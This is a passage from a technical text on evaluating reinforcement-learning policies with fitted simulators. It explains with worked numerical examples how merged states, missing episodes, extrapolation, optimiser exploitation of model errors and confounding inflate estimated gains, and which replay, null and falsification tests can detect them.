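| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
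| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

A simulator asked for users who end up frustrated will produce many of them, but the rate hardly depends on the assistant, so the test can't show which assistant calms people down. The last two columns come from a simulator that sets the user's starting mood and patience before the conversation, then changes the mood in response to what the assistant writes. With the average profile, its rates are slightly higher than those of real users. The low-patience profile separates the assistants much more clearly, but there are no real users with that profile to compare it with.

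Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. Developers can fix the user's traits in advance, or label the user's state at every turn using only the conversation up to that point. If they want to keep labels based on the whole conversation, they can give the simulator a description of the assistant under test, so that it can learn how a label's meaning depends on the assistant.

The correction needed for a new assistant also becomes more erratic as conversations get longer, and the last remedy addresses this. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the correction factor at each turn has a variance of at least η, the variance over T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. In one of their small examples η is 0.125, which gives a bound of 2.2 after ten turns. As a rough practical measure, they compared how much the total number of words written by users varied between conversations. With the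 standard simulator, the variance was 1.8 times that of real users in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those of six or more turns. A simulator with both turn-by-turn states and a description of the assistant stayed within 7 per cent of the real variance at every length.

Removing the leak brought the length of simulated conversations close to that of real ones, but barely changed how often simulated users refined their requests step by step. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, people took 4.3 turns on average. The simulator trained on summaries of whole conversations took 7.4, and the one with turn-by-turn states took 4.8. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for the first simulator and 30 per cent for the second, so most of that gap must have some other cause.

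### Different cases merged into one state

A state can also contain too little information. Suppose half of the firm's new customers always stay and half stay with probability 0.8 each period, and the log doesn't show which customers are which. In the first period 90 per cent stay, which a model with a single active state and a staying probability of 0.9 predicts correctly. After ten periods the model predicts that 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent are still active. The true share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 55 per cent, because by then most of the remaining customers are the ones who never leave.

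The Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, fails here because a customer's past helps predict which group she belongs to. The model estimates her value at 6.90, while the true average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4.17 = 12.08. Pooling up to ten periods for every customer gives an estimated staying probability of 94 per cent, since loyal customers contribute more periods, but the estimated value is still only 9.2.

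This error lowers the estimated value of the usual letter, so it can raise the claimed gain of a replacement. For example, a new letter might slightly irritate loyal customers and win over some of the others, so that everyone stays with probability 0.92. In a model fitted to the first period, the estimated values are 7.94 for the new letter and 6.90 for the usual one, a gain of 15 per cent. The switch actually lowers the value from 12.08 to 7.94, a loss of 34 per cent, even though both staying probabilities are exact for new customers. If the letters swapped roles, the model would predict a loss from a switch that actually produces a large gain.

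Merging different cases makes long stays in a state look rarer than they are. The model therefore undervalues a policy that keeps some people in a good state for a very long time, and overvalues one that leaves some people ill for a very long time. The claimed gain is too high whenever this error favours the target policy more than the behaviour policy.

To check for merged cases, the analyst can add some history to the state and see whether predictions improve on held-out customers. In the example, the retention rate rises to 95 per cent after five periods and 98 per cent after ten, whereas it would be 90 per cent at every stage if the single state were sufficient. Adding the number of periods a customer has been active brings the estimated value of the usual letter to the correct 12.08. If predictions don't improve, other history might still matter. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration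 in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that its states only approximate the patient's condition and are unlikely to fully satisfy the Markov assumption, partly because they may miss earlier treatment. Its 24-hour steps may also miss rapid deterioration.

In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) work out which merged distinctions matter when there is a single decision. They divide each action's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. Merged records are guaranteed to determine the target policy's value only if each action's ratio is the same for all the cases merged into a record.

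Suppose a log does not distinguish between two equally common types of patient, clinicians chose between drugs A and B by tossing a coin, and each drug helped half of those who took it. Giving everyone drug A will help half the patients, however each type responds. But a policy that gives A to one type and B to the other could help anywhere from no one to everyone, depending on which type responds to which drug, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range. For a transition model, it is not enough that the policy treats the merged cases alike, because those cases keep differing in later periods. The model in the example with two letters is wrong even though neither policy distinguishes between customers.

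Wide time windows also merge cases. Lee and colleagues took minute-by-minute step counts from HeartSteps, a trial of tailored suggestions for physical activity, and asked whether a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, a threshold used in a later version of the trial. When they grouped the counts into 5-minute windows, the answer was unclear at about 7 per cent of the 6,590 time points. With 30-minute windows, it was typically unclear at 49 per cent. Adding the 40-minute total to the grouped data resolved every case. An analyst who knows what the target policy depends on can therefore record that quantity directly and may not need finer time steps.

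### Episodes that end early or go missing

Suppose a new computer system sends the new letter and records a departure only if the customer formally cancels. Out of 1,000 active periods, 900 lead to another active period, 50 end in a cancellation and 50 have no further record because the customer stopped ordering. An analyst who drops the incomplete rows gets a retention rate of 900/950, or 94.7 per cent. If the log for the usual letter is complete, the new letter again appears to bring a gain of 45 per cent. If both letters had the same gaps, the error would cancel when the analyst simulated both policies.

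Missing records can also lower a claimed gain. Patients who recover may stop attending a clinic, so those who remain in the log are the ones the treatment helped least. The effect on the gain depends on which patients drop out and which treatment they received.

Minimum-length rules remove episodes in a similar way. To compare step sizes on the same patients, Sun and Tang kept only stays of at least eight hours, which excluded anyone who died or left intensive care sooner. They acknowledge that this may have introduced selection bias. In the original log of 1,000 customers and 10,000 active periods, dropping the roughly 100 customers who left after one active period would raise the retention rate from 90 to 90.9 per cent and the estimated value from 6.90 to 7.33. The estimate is inflated more if an action does its harm early, because the rule then removes the episodes that show the harm.

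The analyst should therefore compare the last recorded state, the actions taken and the episode length in incomplete and complete episodes before dropping any. If the incomplete episodes involve sicker patients or more use of the new treatment, dropping them will probably bias the estimate. Similar records are only partly reassuring, since the outcomes after the last record could still differ. Following up a sample of the missing people, or looking them up in a death register, provides better evidence.

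When follow-up is impossible, the analyst can calculate the gain under the two extreme assumptions about the missing outcomes. If all 50 customers without a further record left, the new letter's retention rate is 90 per cent and the gain is zero. If all 50 stayed, the rate is 95 per cent and the gain is 49 per cent.

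## When the new policy leaves the data behind

A target policy may choose actions that appear nowhere in the log, or lead to states that no logged customer was in. The estimated gain then depends on how the model extrapolates, and optimising a policy in the model tends to favour actions and states for which the extrapolation is too optimistic.

### What a model returns where there are no data

Suppose the catalogue firm has sent its customers one, two or three letters a month and has 10,000 customer-months of data for each. The monthly retention rates were 86, 88 and 90 per cent respectively. Someone now proposes sending seven letters a month. A table of counts has no entry for that action, so the estimated probability that a customer stays is 0/0, and the calculation stops unless the software fills in a default.

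A straight-line regression on the number of letters fits the three logged rates exactly and predicts that 98 per cent of people will stay if sent seven letters. At γ = 0.95 this gives a value of 14.5, which is 110 per cent above the 6.90 for three letters. If seven letters annoy people and only 70 per cent stay, the true value is 2.99, and switching from three letters to seven lowers the value by 57 per cent.

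The regression's output does not show that 98 per cent is a guess. It even makes the outcome look more predictable, since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.14 at 98 per cent and 0.30 at 90. A neural network has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the network's extrapolation need not follow a simple curve that the analyst could inspect. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fitted model as undefined outside the support of the data. Many models match the log where it has data but differ elsewhere, and training returns one of them.

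### How an optimiser turns random errors into a gain

As in the comparison of ten letters, an optimiser favours options whose effects the model overestimates. Outside the data, these errors can also build up from one period to the next. Suppose the state is a customer's monthly spending, and no logged customer spends more than $100. Each month the firm can choose among ten offers it has never made, none of which has any real effect. The model's predictions of their effects have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20.

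If a policy picked offers at random, their predicted effects would be about right on average. An optimiser picks the offer with the highest predicted effect, and with ten offers that prediction is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. The model therefore predicts that a customer who spends $80 will spend about $111 after one simulated month. The second month's prediction starts from a state outside the data, so it would be a guess even for a familiar offer. The optimiser again picks the most favourable error, and predicted spending rises to about $142. After six months the simulated customer spends about $265, while the real one still spends $80. Held-out records could not have revealed this error, because they contain neither these offers nor these spending levels.

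Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, saw signs of model exploitation when they optimised policies for four simulated walking robots in a learned model without safeguards. In three of the four tasks, real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of optimisation. Before that, the unguarded method did about as well as several earlier model-free methods, so moderate optimisation was useful.

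A policy sometimes has to leave the data to improve. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took logs of a simulated robot learning to run and changed the reward so that the robot also had to jump. Their policy earned 4,017 in the real environment, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode. An analyst therefore can't reject every policy that does something new, and needs to know where the model is unreliable.

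### Counting similar records

The most direct check is to count how often the log contains each state and action that the target policy uses. The analyst can do this along simulated trajectories. By the reverse form of the simulation identity, a gap in support matters only if a simulated trajectory runs into it. A useful summary is the share of discounted simulated time spent on pairs with fewer than m records,

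U = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P̂(N(sₜ,aₜ) < m).

For the new letter with 40 records and m = 100, U is 0.51. This includes every period in which the simulated customer is active. "Active" is the best-documented state in the log, so counting states without their actions would have missed the problem.

Ni and colleagues cite a standard result that, with high probability, the error in an estimated transition distribution is at most c/√N(s,a) for some constant c. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many records of action a in state s. The bound covers random error but not bias from confounding.

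With continuous measurements, hardly any state occurs twice, so the analyst estimates a density instead. If x is the combined state and action, a common formula is

f̂(x) ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the function K gives most weight to logged points near x and h sets how near they have to be. The result depends heavily on h and on how the analyst scales the measurements. It also becomes uninformative when there are many of them. One walking robot in the tests by Zhang and colleagues has 24 state measurements and 6 action components, and the log has 200,000 transitions. Dividing each of the 30 numbers into just "high" and "low" gives about a billion cells, so the log can reach at most one in 5,000.

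Low data density also causes false alarms, because a model that includes the right physics may predict accurately far from any data. Kidambi and colleagues note that such a check reflects where one can guarantee accuracy, and that the model may also be accurate elsewhere.

### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to fit several models to the same log, each from a different random starting point, and see where their predictions differ. Ni and colleagues measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions,

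U(s,a) = std{μ₁(s,a), …, μ_N(s,a)},

while Kidambi and colleagues use the largest distance between any two members' predictions. In a simple test with two actions, one of which never occurred in the log, the disagreement that Ni and colleagues measured was about ten times as large for the unseen action.

*UNIQ* (2026) describes the variance across such an ensemble as a reliable proxy for model uncertainty in unfamiliar regions, though its scale depends on the task. The paper uses conformal calibration to set the scale from errors on held-out data. But the held-out data come from the same log, so they can't show whether the scale is right in regions the log doesn't cover.

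Ensemble members can also make the same wrong extrapolation. Suppose the firm fits many straight lines to random resamples of its data on one, two and three letters. At seven letters their predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, four times that at three letters. This gives some warning, but the true error is 28 points. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation would fall to 0.11 points and the error would still be 28.

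Curves with a squared term, fitted to the same resamples, disagree by nearly ten points at seven letters. The size of the disagreement therefore depends on the family of models as well as the data, and an ensemble of networks with the same architecture covers only one family. Models of different kinds, or with different inputs, are a better test, but even they will all reproduce an error in the log itself, such as the false 0.948 in the treatment example.

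Larger ensembles help to some extent. On 12 data sets for simulated walking robots, Ni and colleagues' policies scored an average of 65.9 with 5 models, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

### Varying the length of the rollout

The analyst can also stop the simulation after H steps, add a separate estimate Q of the value from there on, and plot the total against H:

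V̂(H) = Σₜ₌₀^(H−1) γᵗ r̂ₜ + γᴴ Q(ŝ_H).

For the new letter with the false 95 per cent, suppose the analyst sets Q for a customer who is still active to 6.90, the logged value under the usual letter. V̂(H) is then the simulated value of sending the new letter for H months and the usual one afterwards. The estimated gain is 5 per cent at H = 1 and 31 per cent at H = 10, and it approaches 49 per cent as H increases.

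The curve shows how much of a gain depends on long simulation. If most of the gain appears only after the rollouts have gone beyond the range of the logged states, as with the customer who spends $265, it deserves little trust. But the curve would look the same if the letter really did keep 95 per cent of customers. A flat curve doesn't show that the gain is real, because if Q comes from the same wrong model, V̂(H) is 10.26 at every rollout length.

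### Penalties and cut-offs

In 2020, two methods for training policies built such warnings into the model. Yu and colleagues' method, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. By the reverse simulation identity, the true value equals the simulated sum of r − γG, where G is the amount by which the model overstates the true value of the next state. Nobody can compute G without knowing the true values, so MOPO replaces it with an estimate of the model's error, u(s,a), and trains the policy on

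r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a).

Yu and colleagues prove that the simulated value under r̃ is no higher than the policy's true value, provided that u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action and that λ is large enough to cover the range of possible values. The proof also assumes that the reward function is known. If the model also predicts rewards, u must cover the errors in those predictions too.

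In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state and reward. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this "lacks theoretical guarantees". It doesn't measure disagreement between the members, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement. The difference matters in the letter example, where the average predicted standard deviation is lower at seven letters than at three, so a penalty of this kind could favour the action with no data.

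Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, uses a cut-off instead. It labels a state-action pair as known if the ensemble's disagreement is below a threshold, and as unknown otherwise. A simulated trajectory that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where it stays for ever and earns a large negative reward every period. MOPO, by contrast, lets a trajectory take a few risky steps and return to states that the data cover. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the penalty and the cut-off as components that one algorithm can combine.

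A simpler version ends the rollout at the first unknown action. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to entering a HALT state with zero reward. Whether that is pessimistic depends on the rewards. If the reward is −1 for every period a patient is ill, ending the rollout at an unknown treatment removes all later penalties, so the treatment is scored as if it had cured the patient.

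### Why a penalised value does not estimate the gain

MOPO's bound can be worked out for the new letter with the false 95 per cent. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state is worth more than 20. A model that misplaces five points of probability can therefore overstate the discounted value of the next state by at most 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.95. With this penalty, an active customer earns 0.05 per period instead of 1. The table shows what happens with other penalties, taking the usual letter's value of 6.90 from the log:

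| Penalty per active period | Value of the new letter | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.26 | 49% |
| 0.10 | 9.23 | 34% |
| 0.33 | 6.90 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 5.13 | −26% |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | −93% |

The penalty of 0.95 gives a valid lower bound, but anyone who read the bound as an estimate would conclude that a harmless letter destroys nearly all of the firm's business. The penalty that gives the right answer is γG, or 0.95 × 0.05 × 6.90 = 0.33, but computing it requires the true value that the analyst is trying to find. A penalty of 0.10 gives neither an unbiased estimate nor a bound.

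In MOPO, the user chooses λ. Yu and colleagues advise a larger value if u understates the model's error and a smaller one if u overstates it, but an analyst with only a log may be unable to tell which is the case. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that such penalties need careful tuning. Ni and colleagues say that their own study and the ones they compare it with tune settings on the results of running the policies in the real environment. Researchers can do this on the usual benchmarks, but a hospital or a mail-order firm can't.

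A cut-off makes the estimate jump. Suppose an action counts as known if it has at least 50 records. The new letter has 40, so MOReL's model gives a reward of 1 in the first period, then moves to HALT and gives −1 in every later period, for a discounted total of −18. If the threshold is 30 records instead, the letter counts as known and the estimate is 10.26, with no correction.

The second figure is consistent with Kidambi and colleagues' theorem. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the pessimistic value can exceed the true value by up to 2γα/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest error among the known pairs. For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, this bound is 38, which is higher than any policy's value can be. The bound on how far the pessimistic value can fall below the true value includes the term 2E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ), where T is the time until the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment.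 If that happens after ten periods, the term is 24 for the same γ.

The practical results were better than these figures suggest. In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, the policy's value in the pessimistic model closely followed its real return during training and never substantially exceeded it. They conclude that this value is a good surrogate for evaluating policies offline. The result is encouraging for robots with a million logged steps, but it doesn't show that the same threshold would work for another log.

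Subtracting one lower bound from another may not give a lower bound on the gain. Suppose both letters are truly worth 6.90, and the lower bounds are 6.5 for the new letter and 6.0 for the usual one. The difference is 0.5, although the true gain is zero. The analyst should instead subtract the logged average, or an upper limit on it, from the new letter's lower bound. If the result is still positive and u really does bound the model's error, that is strong evidence of an improvement. The analyst can conclude very little from a negative result, because the penalty alone can produce it.

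### When short rollouts cause the inflation

MOPO and several later methods simulate only a few steps from logged states, to limit the growth of errors, and use a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that this shortcut causes much of the overestimation that others had blamed on model error.

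Suppose a machine earns 1 each month, whatever its age, so at γ = 0.95 it is worth 20. The log contains only new machines, the model of ageing is perfect, and every rollout lasts five months. Training sets the value at each age to the month's reward plus the discounted value at the next age. A rollout reaches the age of five months only at its last step, so training uses the value at that age but never updates it. If the network happens to return 100 for that age, the estimated value of a new machine is 4.52 + 0.774 × 100 = 81.9.

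Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. A rollout can reach them at its final step but no earlier, whatever policy it follows. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever of them has the highest arbitrary value. In a small two-dimensional environment with perfect dynamics, the policy ended up heading for one of these states regardless of the rewards. Correcting the values there, for 0.4 per cent of the states sampled in training, solved the problem.

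They then replaced the learned model with the true dynamics in nine standard robot data sets, which reduced the uncertainty penalties to zero. The score fell by more than 80 per cent in five of the nine cases, although it should have risen if model error were the only problem. On one data set for Hopper, a one-legged robot, it fell from 112.6 to 6.1. Scores hardly changed on two of the three data sets for the running robot HalfCheetah.

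The rewards on a two-legged walker support the same conclusion. Simulated rewards would have had to be around 10⁸ to explain the estimated values, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Sims and colleagues suggest that MOPO-style penalties work partly by accident, because model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the data. Their own method instead takes the lowest prediction from several value networks, and it scored 107.2 on the same Hopper data with the true dynamics.

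They acknowledge that models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so the balance may differ elsewhere. The critique applies to anyone who reports the training algorithm's own value estimate as the forecast, but not to an analyst who simulates the target policy to the end of the horizon and adds up the rewards, since that calculation has no learned value at the end.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

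A longer rollout gives less weight to the value at its end, which helps when that value is unreliable. In the machine example, simulating 100 months instead of five reduces the estimate from 81.9 to 20.5. Ni and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2025. It has no penalty and continues each rollout until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its maximum in the log. In most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, far longer than in most earlier methods.

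When Sims and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier, by lowering the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, the average score on the 12 walking-robot data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value estimates were far above the real returns. This supports their explanation. It also contradicts the usual advice to keep rollouts short, at least where the model is good enough and a learned value function completes the estimate.

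It doesn't show that penalties are unnecessary. The best earlier method that used a penalty averaged 83.6 on the same data sets, and adding a penalty to the new method raised its score on one Hopper data set from 54.2 to 105.8. Across 33 data sets, the new method had the best average score on seven, and its lead was statistically significant on three. It was weakest on the 15 data sets where the log covered only a narrow range of behaviour, and was among the best methods on only three of them. Its stopping rule also relies on ensemble disagreement, so a rollout would continue if the models all made the same wrong extrapolation.

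Work from 2026 still uses pessimism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as the usual safeguard outside the support of the data, and *UNIQ* applies a calibrated penalty to the values rather than to the model. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* trains a set of policies with different degrees of caution and later chooses among them in the real environment. These works differ mainly in how they try to train a good policy. Their scores come from running the policy, so they don't measure how accurately anyone could have predicted its gain beforehand.

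### Simulated and real returns in benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues fitted models to logs from nine simulated control tasks, estimated the values of many policies by rolling them out in those models, and compared the resulting ranking with the policies' true returns. Each policy came from one of four training algorithms, none of which used the models under test.

They tested two kinds of model. The standard kind predicts all components of the next state at once, as if their random variation were independent. An autoregressive model predicts one component at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy a printer with ink and half buy neither. A model with independent components predicts that a quarter will buy ink without a printer, so some rollouts continue from a state that never occurs. An autoregressive model can avoid this because it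 takes the predicted printer purchase into account when it predicts the ink purchase.

A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimates put the policies in exactly the right order:

| Task | Standard model | Autoregressive model | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, swimming | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Humanoid, running | 0.35 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Finger, turning an object | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Arm, inserting a ball | 0.06 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
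| Arm, inserting a peg | −0.56 | 0.47 | −0.48 |
| Median of all nine tasks | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The autoregressive model was the best overall and had the lowest median absolute error. But it ranked the policies for inserting a ball partly in reverse order, even though it predicted held-out transitions better than the standard model in that task, as in all the others. Zhang and colleagues fitted 96 models for each of four tasks. Those with the best held-out likelihood generally evaluated policies accurately, but among the poorer models, likelihood was not a useful guide to accuracy.

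These correlations probably overstate the accuracy of a model that the analyst has also used for optimisation, because optimising a policy in the model tends to steer it towards the model's errors. Policies trained without the model have no particular tendency to reach those errors. When judging a claimed gain, the absolute error also matters more than the ranking.

### Fitting the model where the policy will go

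The analyst can try to make the model more accurate for the target policy while fitting it, instead of detecting poor support afterward. In *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Liu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) do this for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. They prove an upper limit on the squared error of the estimated value and train the model to minimize a version of that limit.

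One of the limit's two parts at each step is the model's prediction error on logged histories whose actions have all matched the target policy so far, weighted by the inverse of how common such histories are. The weighting matters when one function has to fit all the actions, because the function would otherwise be less accurate on the rare ones. It would change nothing in a table of counts, where each action has its own estimate.

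The other part concerns the network's representation of the state, which is the set of internal features it uses to make predictions. Among histories that matched the target policy until the previous step, training penalises the distance between the feature distributions of those that match again at this step and those that do not. If the two distributions are similar, what the model learns from people who received the target policy's action is more likely to hold for those who did not.

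Balancing can also remove information the model needs to predict outcomes. In the treatment example, if the log did record severity, treated and untreated patients would differ mainly in how ill they were. The easiest way to make the groups look alike would be to discard some detail about how ill patients were, even though severity also determines the outcome. The prediction-error part of the limit penalizes this, and how much detail is lost depends on the weight given to each part.

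Histories that match the target policy also become scarce as they get longer. If clinicians choose the policy's action half the time, only one history in 1,024 still matches after ten steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to fit a model to long histories. They report that their method had substantially lower errors than earlier model-based and importance-sampling estimators on a classic control task, and improved results in a simulator of HIV treatment.

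Their proof assumes no hidden confounders and that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target policy would take. Balancing can therefore make better use of 40 records of a new letter, but it can't supply information about a letter the firm has never sent.

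## Comparing simulated outcomes with observed ones

A log records what happened under the behaviour policy, so an analyst can simulate that policy in the fitted model and compare the results with outcomes held back from the fitting. This replay test takes little effort and detects several of the errors described so far. It does not detect the false 95 per cent for the new letter, because it mainly checks the model on the behaviour policy, whose value the analyst already knows.

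### The replay test, step by step

1. Split the log by trajectory, so that all of a customer's periods go into either the fitting sample or the test sample.
2. Fit the transition model to the fitting sample. From the same sample, estimate how often the behaviour policy takes each action in each state.
3. Start simulated trajectories from the first state of every test trajectory, and let the estimated behaviour policy choose the actions.
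4. Compare the simulated and recorded trajectories on their average discounted return, on the share of people in each state after every period, and within subgroups.

If the third step feeds the model the logged actions instead, a mismatch between simulated and observed outcomes doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. For example, a nurse raises a patient's insulin because that patient's glucose has risen. If the simulated patient's glucose stayed flat, the simulation gives the logged dose to a patient who would never have received it.

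The comparison of returns can detect smaller errors when there are more test trajectories. With 200 customers on the usual letter, the average logged return has a standard error of about 0.32. A model that puts retention at 91 per cent instead of 90 values a customer at 7.38, which is 7 per cent too high. A test of this size would miss that error about two times in three. With many thousands of customers, the test will reject models over trivial errors, so the size of the difference is more useful than a pass or a fail.

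Simulated and observed returns can also agree by accident. In the firm described earlier, half of new customers never leave and half stay with probability 0.8 each period, and the average customer is worth 12.08. A model with a single active state and a retention rate of 96.55 per cent gives the same value. But it predicts that 70 per cent of customers are still active after ten periods, when the true share is 55 per cent, and that 35 per cent are active after 30 periods, when the true share is 50 per cent. Comparing simulated and recorded states period by period reveals this error. If the recorded share of active customers levels off, that suggests the model has merged different kinds of customer.

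The analyst can group the test trajectories by predicted return, region or starting state, and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each group. A model's predictions may be too high for one group and too low for another, so the errors can cancel in the overall average. If the target policy changes the treatment of only the first group, the underestimate for the second group will not offset the overestimate for the first.

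Grouping single periods by the action taken comes closest to testing the new letter. But if the test sample contains eight of the 40 customers who received it, the model predicts that 7.6 of them will stay, while the true expected number is 7.2. The firm would need to send the new letter to about 185 customers not already in the data to have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model's predicted retention rate of 95 per cent.

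### Why a false gain can pass

The active/lost model passes the replay test perfectly. The behaviour policy sends the usual letter, for which the model has the correct probability of 90 per cent, so the simulated and true values are both 6.90 and the shares of active customers agree after every period. Yet the model's estimated gain for the new letter is 49 per cent. More test data would not reveal the error, because the replay never uses the model's wrong probability for the new letter.

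Suppose instead that the behaviour policy sends the new letter some of the time, at random. The replay then does use the wrong probability, but only in proportion to that share:

| Share of periods with the new letter | Simulated value of the behaviour policy (true value 6.90) | Test customers needed for an 80% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.92 | about 310,000 |
| 10% | 7.13 | about 3,000 |
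| 50% | 8.25 | about 90 |

The model's estimate for the new letter is 10.26 in every row, so the replay is a reasonable test of policies similar to the old one but a very weak test of others.

Confounding can pass even when both actions are common. In a model fitted by counting, the simulated behaviour policy moves from state s to state s′ with probability

Σₐ [N(s,a)/N(s)] × [N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a)] = N(s,s′)/N(s),

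where N(s) is the number of records in state s and N(s,s′) the number that led to s′. The action counts cancel. What remains is how often s′ followed s in the log, whatever anyone did there. This is why simulating the clinicians' own policy did not reveal the confounding in the treatment example. An analyst could shuffle the action labels among all the records in a state before fitting, and the replay would come out the same.

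The test is therefore mostly about the definition of the states, the Markov assumption, changes over time and the errors that build up in long rollouts. It says very little about the effects of actions, which determine the gain. (A regression model doesn't satisfy the equation exactly, but fitting it to the log pulls it in that direction.)

Failing the test doesn't prove that the gain is false either. The earlier model with 92 per cent for both letters fails, yet it gives the correct gain of zero when the analyst simulates both policies in it. Still, if a model cannot reproduce the observed outcomes of the old policy, the analyst should find out why before relying on it for a new one.

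### Null tests

Randomly shuffling the action labels among the records in each state leaves the replay unchanged, but in the shuffled log what happens next no longer depends on the action. Every policy therefore has the same true value, and the true gain is zero. If the analyst repeats the whole procedure on this log, including the fitting, the policy search and the evaluation, any gain that appears is false. Doing this with, say, 1,000 permutations shows how large a gain the procedure tends to find when there is none.

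For the new letter, each permutation assigns the 40 labels to a random set of active periods, about 90 per cent of which led to another active period. As in the earlier calculations, the average false gain is 11 per cent, and 22 per cent of permutations give a gain of 49 per cent or more, so a claimed gain of that size is unremarkable. The result would have been rarer than one in 20 only if all 40 customers had stayed.

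If the firm had tried ten new letters and picked the best, about 92 per cent of the relabelled logs would give a gain of at least 49 per cent. To find this, an analyst has to pick the best letter again in each relabelled log. An analyst who keeps the letter that won in the real log would get the 22 per cent again.

Relabelling has to preserve the features of the log that make false gains likely:

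- Each action should remain as common or as rare in each state as it was. Shuffling labels across the whole log would give a rare treatment more varied patients than it really had and make the problem of support look smaller.
- Records should stay in their trajectories, so that a customer's periods remain related.
- Actions often come in runs, as when a patient stays on a drug for days. Shuffling every period separately breaks up the runs, which matters for any method that compares whole sequences of actions.
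- If the state includes past actions, the analyst has to relabel one period at a time and rebuild the later states from the new labels.

The analyst should exclude the costs of actions from the rewards before the test, because otherwise the true gain won't be zero. For example, if each catalogue costs 65 cents and has no effect, a firm that stops mailing still saves 65 cents per catalogue.

With continuous measurements, the analyst must also decide which states are comparable enough to group together. If the groups are too broad, relabelling removes much of the link between a patient's condition and the treatment. If every group contains a single record, relabelling leaves the log unchanged.

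A null test measures false gains from luck, selection and the convexity of the value formula, but it doesn't detect confounding. In the treatment example with 1,000 patients, shuffling spreads the mild cases evenly between treated and untreated, and the estimated staying probability under treatment then varies around 0.90 with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The model's 0.948 is five standard deviations higher. The null test would therefore correctly rule out luck, but an incautious reader might take that as evidence that the treatment works.

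A negative control, an outcome that the suspected hidden factor affects but the action cannot, can sometimes detect the difference between the groups. For example, today's treatment can't change last week's test results, so if treated patients already had better results last week, after adjusting for the recorded state, the groups probably differed beforehand. This check would miss the strong confounding in the treatment example because severity is redrawn every period, so last week's results don't depend on current severity and would look the same in both groups.

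The refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues comes close to a full null test, because its true gain was zero by design and a published method still estimated a large one. However, they built an artificial world instead of relabelling a real log. Their results show that a null test can expose a faulty procedure, but not how well relabelling would work on a log with long trajectories and rare actions.

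### Falsifying a simulator when the data may be confounded

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) use logged data to show that a digital twin is wrong, with a method that remains valid under any amount of hidden confounding. A digital twin is a simulator of a real process, such as a patient's physiology. They call a twin correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every sequence of actions that someone might impose. They restate the basic result from causal inference that no log, however large, can establish this without further assumptions, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same people under different actions.

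The method starts from the economist Charles Manski's worst-case limits. In the treatment example, 500 of 1,000 patients received the treatment, and 474 of those stayed active. Anywhere from none to all of the other 500 might have stayed active if treated, so the share staying active if everyone had been treated lies between 47.4 and 97.4 per cent. A simulator that predicts 99 per cent is wrong, even if the clinicians chose whom to treat using information missing from the data.

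The model's 94.8 per cent is bound to lie inside the limits. The limits combine the observed outcomes of the treated patients with every possible outcome for the rest, so they always include the treated patients' average, which is what a one-step model fitted by counting predicts. Such a model cannot fail this test on the data it was fitted to. The test is more useful for checking simulators built from outside knowledge, or fitted models that become inaccurate over several steps.

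The limits are also wide. Their width, as a fraction of the possible range, is one minus the share of patients who received the whole sequence of actions. If half the patients receive treatment in each period, independently of earlier periods, the width is 0.5 for one period and 0.94 for four.

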